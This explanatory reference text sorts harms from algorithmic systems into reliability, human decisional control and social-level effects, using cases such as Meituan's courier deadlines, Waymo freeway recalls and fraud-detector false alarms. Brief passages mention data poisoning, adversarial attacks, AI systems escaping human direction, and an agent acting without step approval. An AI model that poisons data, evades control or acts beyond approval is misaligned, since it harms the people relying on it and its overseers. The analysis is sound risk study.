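# Categories of risk from algorithmic systems: reliability, human decisional control and social-level effects

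## What an algorithmic system is, with one example of its risks

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that leads from an input to a result. Examples are long division and the procedure a bank's computer follows to approve or refuse a loan. An *algorithmic system* is software that turns data into a decision, ranking, price, prediction or action, together with the people and procedures around it. The definition includes them because they often determine whether the software does harm. For example, a wrong prediction does little harm if someone checks it, but a great deal if a worker loses pay for not following it.

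Meituan, China's biggest food delivery company, is a very large-scale example. It takes orders through an app and sends couriers on electric scooters to deliver them. According to *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, the company handles more than 60 million orders a day with more than five million active couriers. For each order, software predicts how long the delivery will take and picks the courier.

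In September 2020 the state-owned magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Stuck in the System", based on a six-month investigation among riders, station managers and social scientists. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about labour in China, translated it into English. The report relies mostly on interviews and gives riders pseudonyms, so it is better evidence of how the system affected particular people than of how common those effects were.

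### Written rules and learned models

A programmer can predict delivery times by writing a rule. For example, the rule might allow ten minutes for the kitchen, four minutes per kilometre and five more for rain, which gives 27 minutes for a three-kilometre order on a wet day. Anyone can read such a rule and argue with it, but it ignores any factor the programmer left out, such as the queue for the lift in an office tower at noon.

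The other way is machine learning. Engineers collect records of past deliveries, with the distance, hour, restaurant, weather and duration of each trip. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions differ as little as possible from the recorded times. Nobody writes the resulting rule, which may consist of millions of numbers. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026) that early programs ran entirely on explicit rules people set in advance, while training data now shape the output as well. A fault in the data can therefore cause faulty predictions even when the code contains no errors.

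Working systems often combine a learned model with other estimates. When Meituan explained its delivery times in September 2021, it described four, as Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reported. A machine-learning model produces one of them from the details of the order and from local supply and demand. The other three, which Meituan calls "protection times", reflect conditions in the city, the usual length of each stage of a delivery, and the distance. The app uses the longest of the four:

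T = max(T_model, T_city, T_stages, T_distance)

The protection times can lengthen the learned estimate but never shorten it. This helps a rider only if at least one protection time is long enough for a lawful trip.

### Systems that advise, decide and act

Systems also differ in what happens to their output. An advisory system makes a suggestion that a person may ignore, like the route on a rider's phone. A deciding system, like Meituan's dispatch software, produces a result that takes effect unless somebody intervenes. Meituan's software usually gives a rider three to five orders at a time. Five orders mean ten stops, and since each pickup must come before its drop-off, there are 10!/2⁵ = 113,400 possible sequences, too many for a human dispatcher to compare even for one rider.

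An agent goes further by choosing and carrying out a series of steps towards a goal, checking the results as it goes. An agent on a delivery platform, told to keep late orders below three percent, might write to restaurants, move orders between riders and refund customers without anyone approving each step. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told *People's Daily* in July 2026 that AI still made decisions alone in only a few settings, but that it increasingly took part in decisions and that large models were developing towards agents.

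Software that only gives advice can still constrain people through the procedures around it. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for less than a week told *Renwu* that the app had given her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and had calculated her delivery time from that shortest route. She was free to ride another way, but her delivery time was still based on the walking route.

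### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. *Harm* is injury or damage, and for algorithmic systems it also includes losses such as docked pay. A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A delivery deadline too short to meet without breaking traffic laws is a hazard, and a rider's broken leg is a harm. The risk depends on how many riders get such deadlines, how often they run red lights to meet them and how bad the crashes are. At large scale, even a rare harm can occur daily. If one order in ten million ended in a serious injury (an invented rate), 60 million orders a day would cause six such injuries daily.

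The words also help to sort remedies. A longer deadline removes the hazard, a helmet makes the harm less severe, and insurance pays for harm that has already happened.

The risk is harder to measure than to define. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 road accidents involving parcel and food couriers in Shanghai in 2017, with nine people dead and 134 injured. These figures do not separate crashes caused by tight deadlines from the rest. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders since 2017, told *Renwu* that shrinking delivery times must be the most important cause of the growing number of accidents. Her view deserves weight, though a larger number of riders would also have raised the count.

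### One Chinese word for safety and security

English distinguishes *safety*, the prevention of harm in general, from *security*, which usually implies an adversary. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out, so translators have to choose. A 2025 Chinese national standard on generative AI uses "security" in its own English title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), reasoning that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

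In Chinese policy, "algorithm security" covers threats to political and social order as well as accidents and attacks. Nine Chinese agencies issued a policy on it in 2021, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). The policy calls for assessments of flaws in an algorithm's design and of the ideological, social-justice and ethical risks of using it. One of its aims is to protect the order of information, markets and society. The 2025 standard lists 31 risks, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list.

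English-language debate about "AI safety" is mostly narrower, centring on accidents, misuse and loss of control over powerful systems. It leaves couriers' pay to labour law and unfair prices to consumer law. Chinese regulators address such matters together. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) describes one campaign that covered repetitive news feeds, manipulated lists of trending topics, price discrimination against loyal customers and the treatment of delivery workers. Vocabulary makes it easy to group these issues, but doing so is also a political choice, which China Media Project attributes to the Communist Party's priority on control.

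### When the estimate is wrong

Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years, told *Renwu* that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Better dispatching can explain part of such a fall, because a rider with well-chosen orders wastes less time. But riders also described plainly mistaken estimates. One complained that the app had measured a trip as five kilometres in a straight line when it was seven by road. Another showed a screenshot of a route that ran against the traffic for nearly two kilometres.

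Learning from past deliveries can make such errors worse. A rider in the suburbs of Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved five minutes on each order. Suppose a lawful trip takes 35 minutes and an unlawful one takes 30. If half the riders break the rules, the recorded average is 32.5 minutes, and a model trained on those records will predict about that. Riders who obey the law are now late, so some of them start breaking it, and the next average is lower. Each round of training fits the records correctly, but the deadline becomes harder for a careful rider to meet.

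In a reply to a member of the city's legislature, Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局, 2025) acknowledged public concern that traffic violations kept shortening the estimates. It reported that platforms had since removed suspiciously fast orders, and orders involving violations, from the data their algorithms use. It did not report how many minutes the violations had taken off the estimates.

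The day after the *Renwu* report, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexible time, and longer deadlines or a halt to orders in bad weather. A year later it was working on a more basic change, replacing the exact arrival time with a range. According to a Chinese legal commentary translated by the American think tank CSIS, Meituan did make this change, under pressure from public opinion.

A range is a more accurate prediction than a single time, since delivery times vary even when everyone rides normally. If a platform set the deadline at the median time, half of all deliveries would be late. Riders gain only if they have longer before a delivery counts as late, so a range that ends at the old deadline doesn't help them. A range also doesn't fix a bad route, and Caixin doubted in 2021 that Meituan's adjustments would solve that problem.

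### A rider and a manager who cannot change the terms

Riders would have had little say over their work even if the estimate had been correct. Full-time riders received whatever orders the system assigned. Gig riders could refuse an order, but those who refused too often had fewer orders available to them. Gig riders also lost half the fee if a delivery was one minute late.

Jin, the station manager, formally had more authority. When heavy rain overwhelmed the software, he could enter the system and move orders by hand from one rider to another. In practice, this mostly added to riders' loads, because the software stopped at 12 orders per rider while manual dispatch had no limit, and a rider could end up with as many as 26. A supervisor at Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, told *Renwu* that manual dispatch was meant to get every rider working at the limit of their speed. Jin needed fewer orders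 on those days, but after 2018 Meituan no longer let his station ask for a cap. He could not easily send tired riders home either, since the station's rating depended on its late orders and the lowest-ranked tenth of stations in each region risked closure.

Other arrangements are possible. The grocery chain Hema (盒马) says in its algorithm notice that a human dispatcher reassigns deliveries based on current conditions and riders' reports. This is the company's own account, and it does not specify how often dispatchers do this. Still, the company chooses what a manager may change, and the mathematics of dispatching does not determine that choice.

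### When the whole industry speeds up

Between 2016 and 2019, the average delivery time across China's delivery industry fell by ten minutes. Much of this came from the technology working as its owners intended. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that four riders could now carry as many orders as five had before. In the third quarter of 2019, the company earned 0.04 yuan more and spent 0.12 yuan less on each order than a year earlier, a combined gain of about 400 million yuan over 2.5 billion orders.

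Customers adjusted as well. One told *Renwu* that he used to watch television happily until his food came, but that the app's unrealistic promises had made the wait unbearable. Once customers expect delivery in 30 minutes, a platform that allows 40 minutes risks losing them. A rider who moves to a competitor faces much the same deadlines. Zhao (赵, 2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！* ("Fines for late riders bow out"), describes an industry stuck for years in the belief that whoever reformed first would lose.

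That helps to explain why the later remedies covered many companies at once. Zhao reports that 18 platforms in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcels had signed agreements on their algorithms and work rules with China's official trade union federation by November 10, 2026. The agreements cover more than 25 million workers. Meituan and its competitor Taobao Flash Sale have ended fines for late delivery, and people rather than software now have the main role in judging appeals. In parts of Suzhou, an app adds the time a rider spends at red lights to the deadline, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Yun Fei (云飞, 2026) reports in *美团推进算法治理优化* that Meituan also logs riders off after 12 hours of work in a day.

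Meituan still penalizes riders for lateness, but with a points system instead of a fine. A rider who loses too many points must take training or stop accepting orders for a time. These accounts come largely from the companies, the union federation and state media, and they describe the new rules but not accident rates under them.

### Three categories of risk

The delivery platform illustrates three categories of risk, which can occur together but need different remedies. A system has a *reliability* problem when a flaw in its objective, data or construction keeps it from doing what it is meant to do, as when a model fitted to unlawful rides sets a deadline that a lawful rider cannot meet. People lose *human decisional control* when they are responsible for a decision, or subject to it, but cannot really understand, change or stop it, as happened to Jin on a rainy night. *Social-level effects*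 are changes in a market, in public opinion or in an institution that result from the use of algorithms at scale, such as the faster pace that competing platforms set for millions of riders. These effects can occur even when each system works as intended.

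## How the three categories are defined and what falls between them

The three categories sort harms by cause, because the cause determines what has to change. A system is *reliable* only if it does what it is meant to do, with a known error rate, in the conditions where people use it. *Human decisional control* depends on what a person can do about a decision in practice, regardless of their formal authority. A change in a market, public opinion or an institution is a *social-level effect* only if widespread use of algorithmic systems has produced it.

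"Meant to do" covers both the operator's purpose and basic safety. A system that sets deadlines delivery riders can meet only by running red lights is unsafe, even if the company is happy with them. A flaw that makes a system unsafe even when engineers build it exactly as planned is a *design defect*, and courts have their own test for it.

### Three questions for sorting a case

The following questions are a working aid devised for this reference, not an established legal or scientific test.

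1. *Design:* would a better design of this one system remove the harm?
2. *Decision:* would the harm disappear if a person with authority, information and time really decided?
3. *Scale:* would the harm disappear if few people used the system?

Each question is about changing one thing while everything else stays the same. A yes to the question about design points to reliability, a yes to the one about the decision points to human decisional control, and a yes to the one about scale points to a social-level effect. The answer to more than one question can be yes for the same case.

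One example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Chinese authorities used health codes, phone displays whose colour determined whether a person could move about freely. The legal scholar Hao Zhibin (2023), in *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* ("Risk scenarios of algorithmic administration and their legal regulation"), describes a code that turned red because of a location error. It stayed red after the location was corrected, and its owner had to quarantine. A better design would have updated the colour. An official who had the corrected record, a few minutes to read it and the power to change the colour could also have prevented the quarantine. The error did not depend on scale, since it could have occurred in a system with a single user.

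Human decisional control requires authority, information and time, and people often lack the information. Hao cites a survey with 6,941 responses in which 56% of users had little or no idea how companies applied algorithms, and 65% had little or no idea why.

The scale question is easy to misread, because almost any harm shrinks in total when fewer people use a system. Let N be the number of uses and h(N) the average harm per use. The total harm is then

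H(N) = N × h(N)

Suppose a loan model wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants. It refuses two out of 100 and 20,000 out of a million, but h stays at 0.02. Scale increases the total harm but doesn't cause it, so the answer is no. Now suppose a navigation app sends drivers down a side street to save four minutes. This works for a handful of drivers, but if 2,000 follow the same advice in an hour, the street jams and everyone loses time, including the residents. Here h is close to zero when N is small and grows with N, so the answer is yes.

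The app's developer might be able to fix the jam by spreading drivers over several streets, in which case the answer to the design question would also be yes. But if five competing apps all recommend the same street, redesigning one of them barely helps, which is why the design question refers to "this one system".

The questions share a weakness with the "but-for" tests of causation used in law, which ask whether a harm would have happened without a given cause. Such tests fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a petrol station's pricing software overstates the station's costs, while similar software at rival stations has pushed up prices across the town. If the owner corrects the error, the station still charges the high local price. If the rivals drop their software, the error still keeps this station's price high. Drivers overpay either way,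 so the answers to the design and scale questions are both no, even though both faults are real. When all three answers are no, it's therefore worth testing the changes in pairs before concluding that the harm lies outside the categories.

### Where the division comes from

This exact division has no known single author. It closely resembles the "TRC paradigm", which Chinese computer scientists proposed for the safety of intelligent algorithms. TRC stands for trustworthiness, regulatability and controllability, and each property applies to a larger unit than the one before. The algorithm itself should be trustworthy, so researchers need to determine where its uncertain results deserve trust. An algorithm that serves people should be regulatable, which requires ways to monitor opaque models. The wider social system, in which people and machines depend on each other, should be controllable,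 which requires people to be able to detect when it approaches a critical point.

The middle step, regulatability, is about oversight of a service, while human decisional control is about the people who make or receive a particular decision. For example, an inspector might be able to audit every part of a loan service even if its clerks cannot overturn any refusals.

The idea of grouping markets and public opinion together came from Chinese policy. The 2021 Guiding Opinions, in DigiChina's translation, have the general aim of protecting the order of information, markets and society. They tell officials to watch for changes in how information spreads, in market norms and in users' behaviour. They also name three abuses to prevent: interfering with public opinion, suppressing competition and harming users' rights. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, gave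 nearly the same reasons for its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A commentary translated by CSIS quotes the regulator as saying that discrimination, overcharging of loyal customers and induced addiction disturb the same three kinds of order and challenge ideological security.

"Order" does not quite match the category of social-level effects. One company can disturb market order by rigging its own search results, even if its system is not widely used. A change in public opinion may trouble a government without harming anybody. The Chinese documents also have no separate category for human decisional control, though they cover parts of it. The Guiding Opinions call for companies to explain results and accept complaints, and the 2022 rules let users switch recommendations off.

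More recently, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University discussed all three concerns in an interview with People's Daily. Xiao listed technical limits such as biased training data and invented answers, called keeping a human in the loop a principle that must not be broken, and warned of systemic risk as more of society depends on algorithms.

### How other classifications divide the subject

Much of the disagreement between classifications comes from differences in what they classify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and divides its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters,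 and systemic risks as wider harms to society from widespread use. Four of the eight kinds of risk that Bengio and colleagues examine fall under malicious use. They leave out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems and leave broader concerns to other assessments.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had made a similar division between accidents, misuse and structural risks in a 2019 essay. They argued that considering only accidents and misuse misses how a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances. Their structural risks are the nearest equivalent of social-level effects.

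Chinese standard-setters made a comparable addition a few years later. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, China's most influential AI standards body. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its application. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the September 2025 version added "derivative" risks, such as job losses, pressure on energy supplies and the amplification of bias. China Daily also describes this class as new and links it to "macro social systems". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to the 2024 version, which appears to be a mistake.

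TC260's 2025 framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Wide use can therefore raise the grade of any risk, including an ordinary software fault. The three categories don't measure severity, so a regulator who uses them still has to decide which cases to address first.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, started from the people who suffer the harm. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and arrived at five types:

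- *Representational harms* reinforce demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about social groups.
- *Allocative harms* deprive groups of opportunities or resources, such as housing or jobs.
- *Quality-of-service harms* occur when a system works worse for some groups than for others.
- *Interpersonal harms* damage relations between people or a person's sense of agency, and include loss of privacy and technology-assisted violence.
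- *Societal harms* affect whole systems, such as politics, culture or the environment.

These types of harm can occur in all three categories. A lost job opportunity is an allocative harm whether it came from a faulty model, a recruiter's inability to override the model, or the use of one model across an industry. A person seeking compensation will mainly care about the type of harm, while an engineer or regulator trying to prevent similar cases also needs to know the cause.

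Hao's classification covers only governments' use of algorithms. Its technical risks include bad data, as when a camera-system fault led one locality to cancel more than 1,000 traffic violations. Its legal risks include uncertainty over who is responsible and the loss of a citizen's chance to be heard before a penalty. Its value risks arise when efficiency displaces fairness, for instance when software calculates a fine correctly but without considering the driver's circumstances. Hao doubts that software can make such moral judgements. If Hao is right, the answer to the decision question is yes for most value risks. But an official under pressure to clear cases quickly might ignore the driver's circumstances too.

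| Classification | Nearest to reliability | Nearest to human decisional control | Nearest to social-level effects | Largely outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC paradigm | Trustworthiness | Regulatability, in part | Controllability | None |
| Bengio and colleagues | Reliability challenges | Risks to human autonomy | Labour-market impacts | Malicious use |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accidents | No separate class | Structural risks | Misuse |
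| TC260's 2025 framework | Inherent risks and some application risks | No separate class | Derivative risks | Criminal uses |
| Shelby and colleagues | Quality-of-service harms | Loss of agency | Societal harms | Privacy violations and technology-assisted violence |
| Hao | Technical risks | Legal risks and most value risks | No separate class | None |

The category of human decisional control is the least settled, partly because "control" has several meanings. Bengio and colleagues class "loss of control" as a malfunction, meaning that AI systems escape human direction. Liu Yuqing and colleagues (2021), writing about artificial general intelligence, name three sources of danger: models that people cannot explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that people cannot control. All three are properties of the machine, but people can also lose decisional control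 to very simple software. A clerk who may not depart from a ten-line scoring program has lost it, even though the program has no goals and is easy to understand.

### Misuse and attack

Suppose a criminal uses a text generator to write convincing fake bank letters. The generator works as intended. The criminal has the authority, information and time to decide, and does decide. One letter may be enough to empty one account. The case therefore seems to fit none of the three categories.

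The answer on design can change if the developer has committed to making the generator refuse fraudulent requests, because a generator that writes the letter anyway has then failed at something it is meant to do. But this covers only some misuse, because a filter that checks only the text cannot tell whether a polite request to confirm an address comes from a bank or a thief.

A hostile attack targets the system itself. An attacker might alter a road sign so that a car's software misreads it, or insert false records into training data, which is called data poisoning. Such attacks defeat the operator's purpose, and a more robust design would often stop them. They belong mostly under reliability, provided that the "conditions where people use it" include adversaries. Attacks using stolen passwords are harder to classify, because the algorithm may work perfectly for whoever logs in.

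An attack can also have a social-level effect. Xiao warned that an attack on widely used algorithms, or a systematic bias in them, could spread quickly through finance, medicine, transport and energy. Better security would remove the original fault, and less dependence on the same system would limit how far the damage spreads.

TC260 divides hostile conduct more finely. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that the new framework lists adversarial attacks under technical issues, poisoning under data risks, malicious exploitation under application risks, and help for criminals under societal risks. This arrangement lets engineers find the problems relevant to their stage of the work, but it obscures how much of the total risk comes from people who intend harm.

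### Discrimination and privacy

Discrimination can have any of the three causes. Shelby and colleagues cite research on speech recognition in which the word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. If Black speakers made up 10% of users and white speakers the rest, the overall rate would be

0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.206

A company that published only this average would report an error rate of about 21%, even though one group faced 35%. A "known error rate" therefore has to be known for each group that uses the system. The gap between groups is a reliability problem, and training on more varied speech would be an obvious first remedy.

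Hiring is harder to classify. Suppose an employer wants the best candidates, but its software has learned from past decisions to rank men above equally qualified women. The software fails at its purpose, so the answer to the design question is yes. A recruiter with enough time and information might have noticed the bias, so the answer to the decision question is also yes. The answer to the scale question depends on how one describes the harm. A woman whom the software rejects for one job suffers that harm even if no other employer uses it. If most employers in her field use it, she is shut out of an occupation, and that larger harm would disappear if few of them did.

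Other discrimination fits none of the categories. "Big data swindling" is a Chinese term for using customers' data to charge some of them, often the loyal ones, more for the same thing. The software does what the company wants, a manager with full control may have ordered it, and a single shop can do it, so no question can be answered with a clear yes. Counting a fairer pricing system as a "better design" would make the design question cover every harmful choice a company puts into software, and it would no longer separate mistakes from policies.

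TC260's framework also places bias in more than one category. Geopolitechs lists biased training data among inherent risks, while SESEC lists the amplification of bias among derivative ones. Both placements make sense because a bias can start in the data and end up in an institution, so anyone who checks only one category will miss part of the problem. The draft of China's 2022 rules banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels that platforms attach to people to choose content for them, but the final text omits the ban, as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* notes. The commentary that CSIS translated defends the omission, arguing that the wording was too broad and vague to apply. The rules do prohibit unreasonable differences in price based on customers' preferences or habits, which is narrower and easier to check.

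Privacy fits the categories worst. A leak caused by faulty software is a reliability problem, but many privacy violations involve no fault. Shelby and colleagues mention shopping analytics that correctly inferred a young woman's pregnancy before her father knew. A more accurate model would expose more such secrets. Human review would not necessarily help, because a manager who checked every advertisement might have sent the same ones. Human decisional control does not cover the harm, because the woman lost control over a fact about herself rather than over a decision. A single shop could have made the inference, so the case does not meet the scale test for social-level effects either.

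### When overlaps and gaps are faults

Overlaps between categories are common. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the works they reviewed. In a classification meant for counting incidents, overlaps would be a serious fault because the same event would be counted twice, but for regulation they are often useful. The health-code case had two causes, so it calls for both accurate updates and an official who can correct a mistake quickly. Overlaps cause trouble mainly when each category belongs to a different agency and each waits for the other to act. To avoid this, China's Guiding Opinions direct the internet regulator and other departments to set up a permanent system for joint action.

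Gaps are more dangerous, because no one may be responsible for a harm that falls outside every category. In a 2020 Chinese consumer survey about the conduct of online platforms, cited in the CSIS translation, the top concerns were misuse of personal data (50%) and big data swindling (20%). Both fall largely outside the three categories, so a legislature that treated the categories as a complete checklist would miss what those consumers minded most. Other rules in China cover part of the gap. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 deals with personal data, the 2022 rules deal with unfair prices, and fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses.

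A fourth category for deliberate harm would close much of the gap. The case for adding it is strong with general-purpose AI, where half the risks that Bengio and colleagues examine come from malicious use. It is weaker with systems that set prices, rank news, dispatch workers or decide claims, because the operator is usually a known company that a regulator can reach. Intent can also accompany any of the three causes. A company might deliberately leave a defect in place, deny its staff the power to correct decisions or exploit its hold on a market. It therefore works better to ask separately in each case whether somebody wanted the outcome or knowingly accepted it. The answer affects who deserves punishment, but the system, the decision procedure or the scale of use may need changing either way.

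## Reliability: how algorithms fail through defects in their design

Algorithms can fail without an attacker or bad intent. Programmers make coding errors, train models on poor data or set an objective that measures the wrong thing. A system may also encounter conditions unlike those in its training, or produce a wrong answer that sounds certain. Engineers can find coding errors by comparing the code with the programmers' plan. The other faults can arise even when the code follows the plan, so engineers have to look for them in the data, the objective and the results.

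### Faults in code, data and objectives

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its software for detecting attacks on computers. The update contained a rule with 21 inputs, but the program that applied the rule supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside the list of inputs, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. The company later explained that its tests had missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never needed to read it.

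Faults in data can be harder to remove. Static-99 is a scoring tool used in the United States to estimate whether a sex offender will offend again. Gu and Guo (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* ("Public governance of algorithmic bias"), point out that its data on Native Americans came from a sample preselected for high risk, while its data on Black and Hispanic people came from more ordinary samples. Some of the difference in scores between the groups may therefore come from how researchers chose the samples. Collecting more records in the same way would make the estimates more precise but would not remove any difference caused by the sampling.

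A system with good data can still fail if it has the wrong objective. Gu and Guo describe job advertisements in science and engineering that reached more men than women. Women who saw advertisements were more likely to respond to them, so reaching women cost more. At invented prices of $10 per thousand views among men and $15 among women, software set to buy as many views as possible with $3,000 would buy 300,000 views from men and none from women. The software would meet its objective, but the employer wanted good applicants, and the number of views is a poor measure of that. The employer could set a minimum share of views for each sex or count suitable applications instead, but would get fewer views for the same money.

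### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

A model can also fail because the world differs from its training data. Xu (2026), in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, gives the example of a company that trains a self-driving car only on motorways and then uses it in a city. Roadworks and floods cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, since they can make a road impassable overnight.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, then recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA wrote in its letter about the recall that the software might slow a car down and then let it drive into standing water.

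In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 taxis that used its fifth-generation driving system. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which gives two possible causes for cars entering freeway construction zones at speed. The software might fail to recognize the zone, or it might put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would solve only the first problem, because a car that identifies the cones can still drive past them if its software ranks a merging lorry as the greater danger.

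The problem continued after the recall. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May, told the regulator in June about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and later resumed service. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that on November 5 three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on Route 101. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

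California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had them. It said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated". The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

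Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless very good. Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 per million for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure is adjusted upward because people do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74%.

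Independent research supports Waymo's safety claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After excluding crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

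However, the 82% figure doesn't settle the dispute about freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where the incursions happened. The figure also counts only injuries. Three cars that drive into a work zone and hit nobody seriously endanger anyone working there, but the figure wouldn't reflect that danger until somebody was hurt.

Averages also hide differences on ordinary streets. In Waymo's data, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, a narrower measure than the one IIHS used.

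### Wrong answers that sound certain

A language model writes fluently whether or not the content is true, so readers can't judge its advice by its tone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The news site The Markup reported in 2024 that the chatbot told employers, among other things, that they could take a share of their workers' tips.

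A partial remedy is to have the system attach a probability to each answer. This helps only if the probabilities are themselves reliable, and researchers check that in two ways. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. To measure calibration, a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

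calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and another 100 at 60%, and 60 in each group are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15.

*Discrimination* is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but that number doesn't help users decide which answers to check. To measure discrimination, researchers take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. A useful system needs both calibration and discrimination, and it can improve in one without improving in the other.

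### A fraud detector with mostly false alarms

Error rates can also mislead when the event a system looks for is rare. Suppose an insurer screens 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
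| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent is

9,000 / (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15%

The insurer's detector flags 90% of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 5% of the 990,000 honest ones, so more than five honest people come under suspicion for every fraudster it catches. Only 15% of flagged claims are fraudulent, much lower than the detector's rates suggest, because there are so many more honest claims. Catching every fraud would raise that share to just 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of honest claims would raise it to 48%, so the insurer should work on false alarms first.

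Overall accuracy is almost useless here, because the detector is right about 94.95% of claims, while software that never flagged anything would be right about 99%. The share of flags that are correct, 15% here, also depends on where the insurer uses the detector. In a branch of insurance where 10% of claims are fraudulent, a detector with the same error rates would be right about two-thirds of its flags. A supplier's figure from one market is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform in another.

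False alarms can also fall unevenly on different groups, as the speech recognition errors did. Suppose one district sends a tenth of the honest claims, and 23% of them are wrongly flagged, compared with 3% elsewhere. The overall rate would still be 5%, but that district would account for 22,770 of the 49,500 false alarms, or 46%. An honest claim from there would be nearly eight times as likely to lead to a wrongful investigation as one from elsewhere.

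The 49,500 false alarms may be tolerable if a flag leads only to a quick second look and the reviewers don't grow careless, but if a flag stops a payment automatically, tens of thousands of honest people go without their money.

### Small errors over long tasks

An agent acts in many steps, so a small error rate per step can add up to a large one. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing n steps is

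P = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish only about 37% of 100-step tasks. To finish 90% of them, it could make an error in only about one of every 950 steps.

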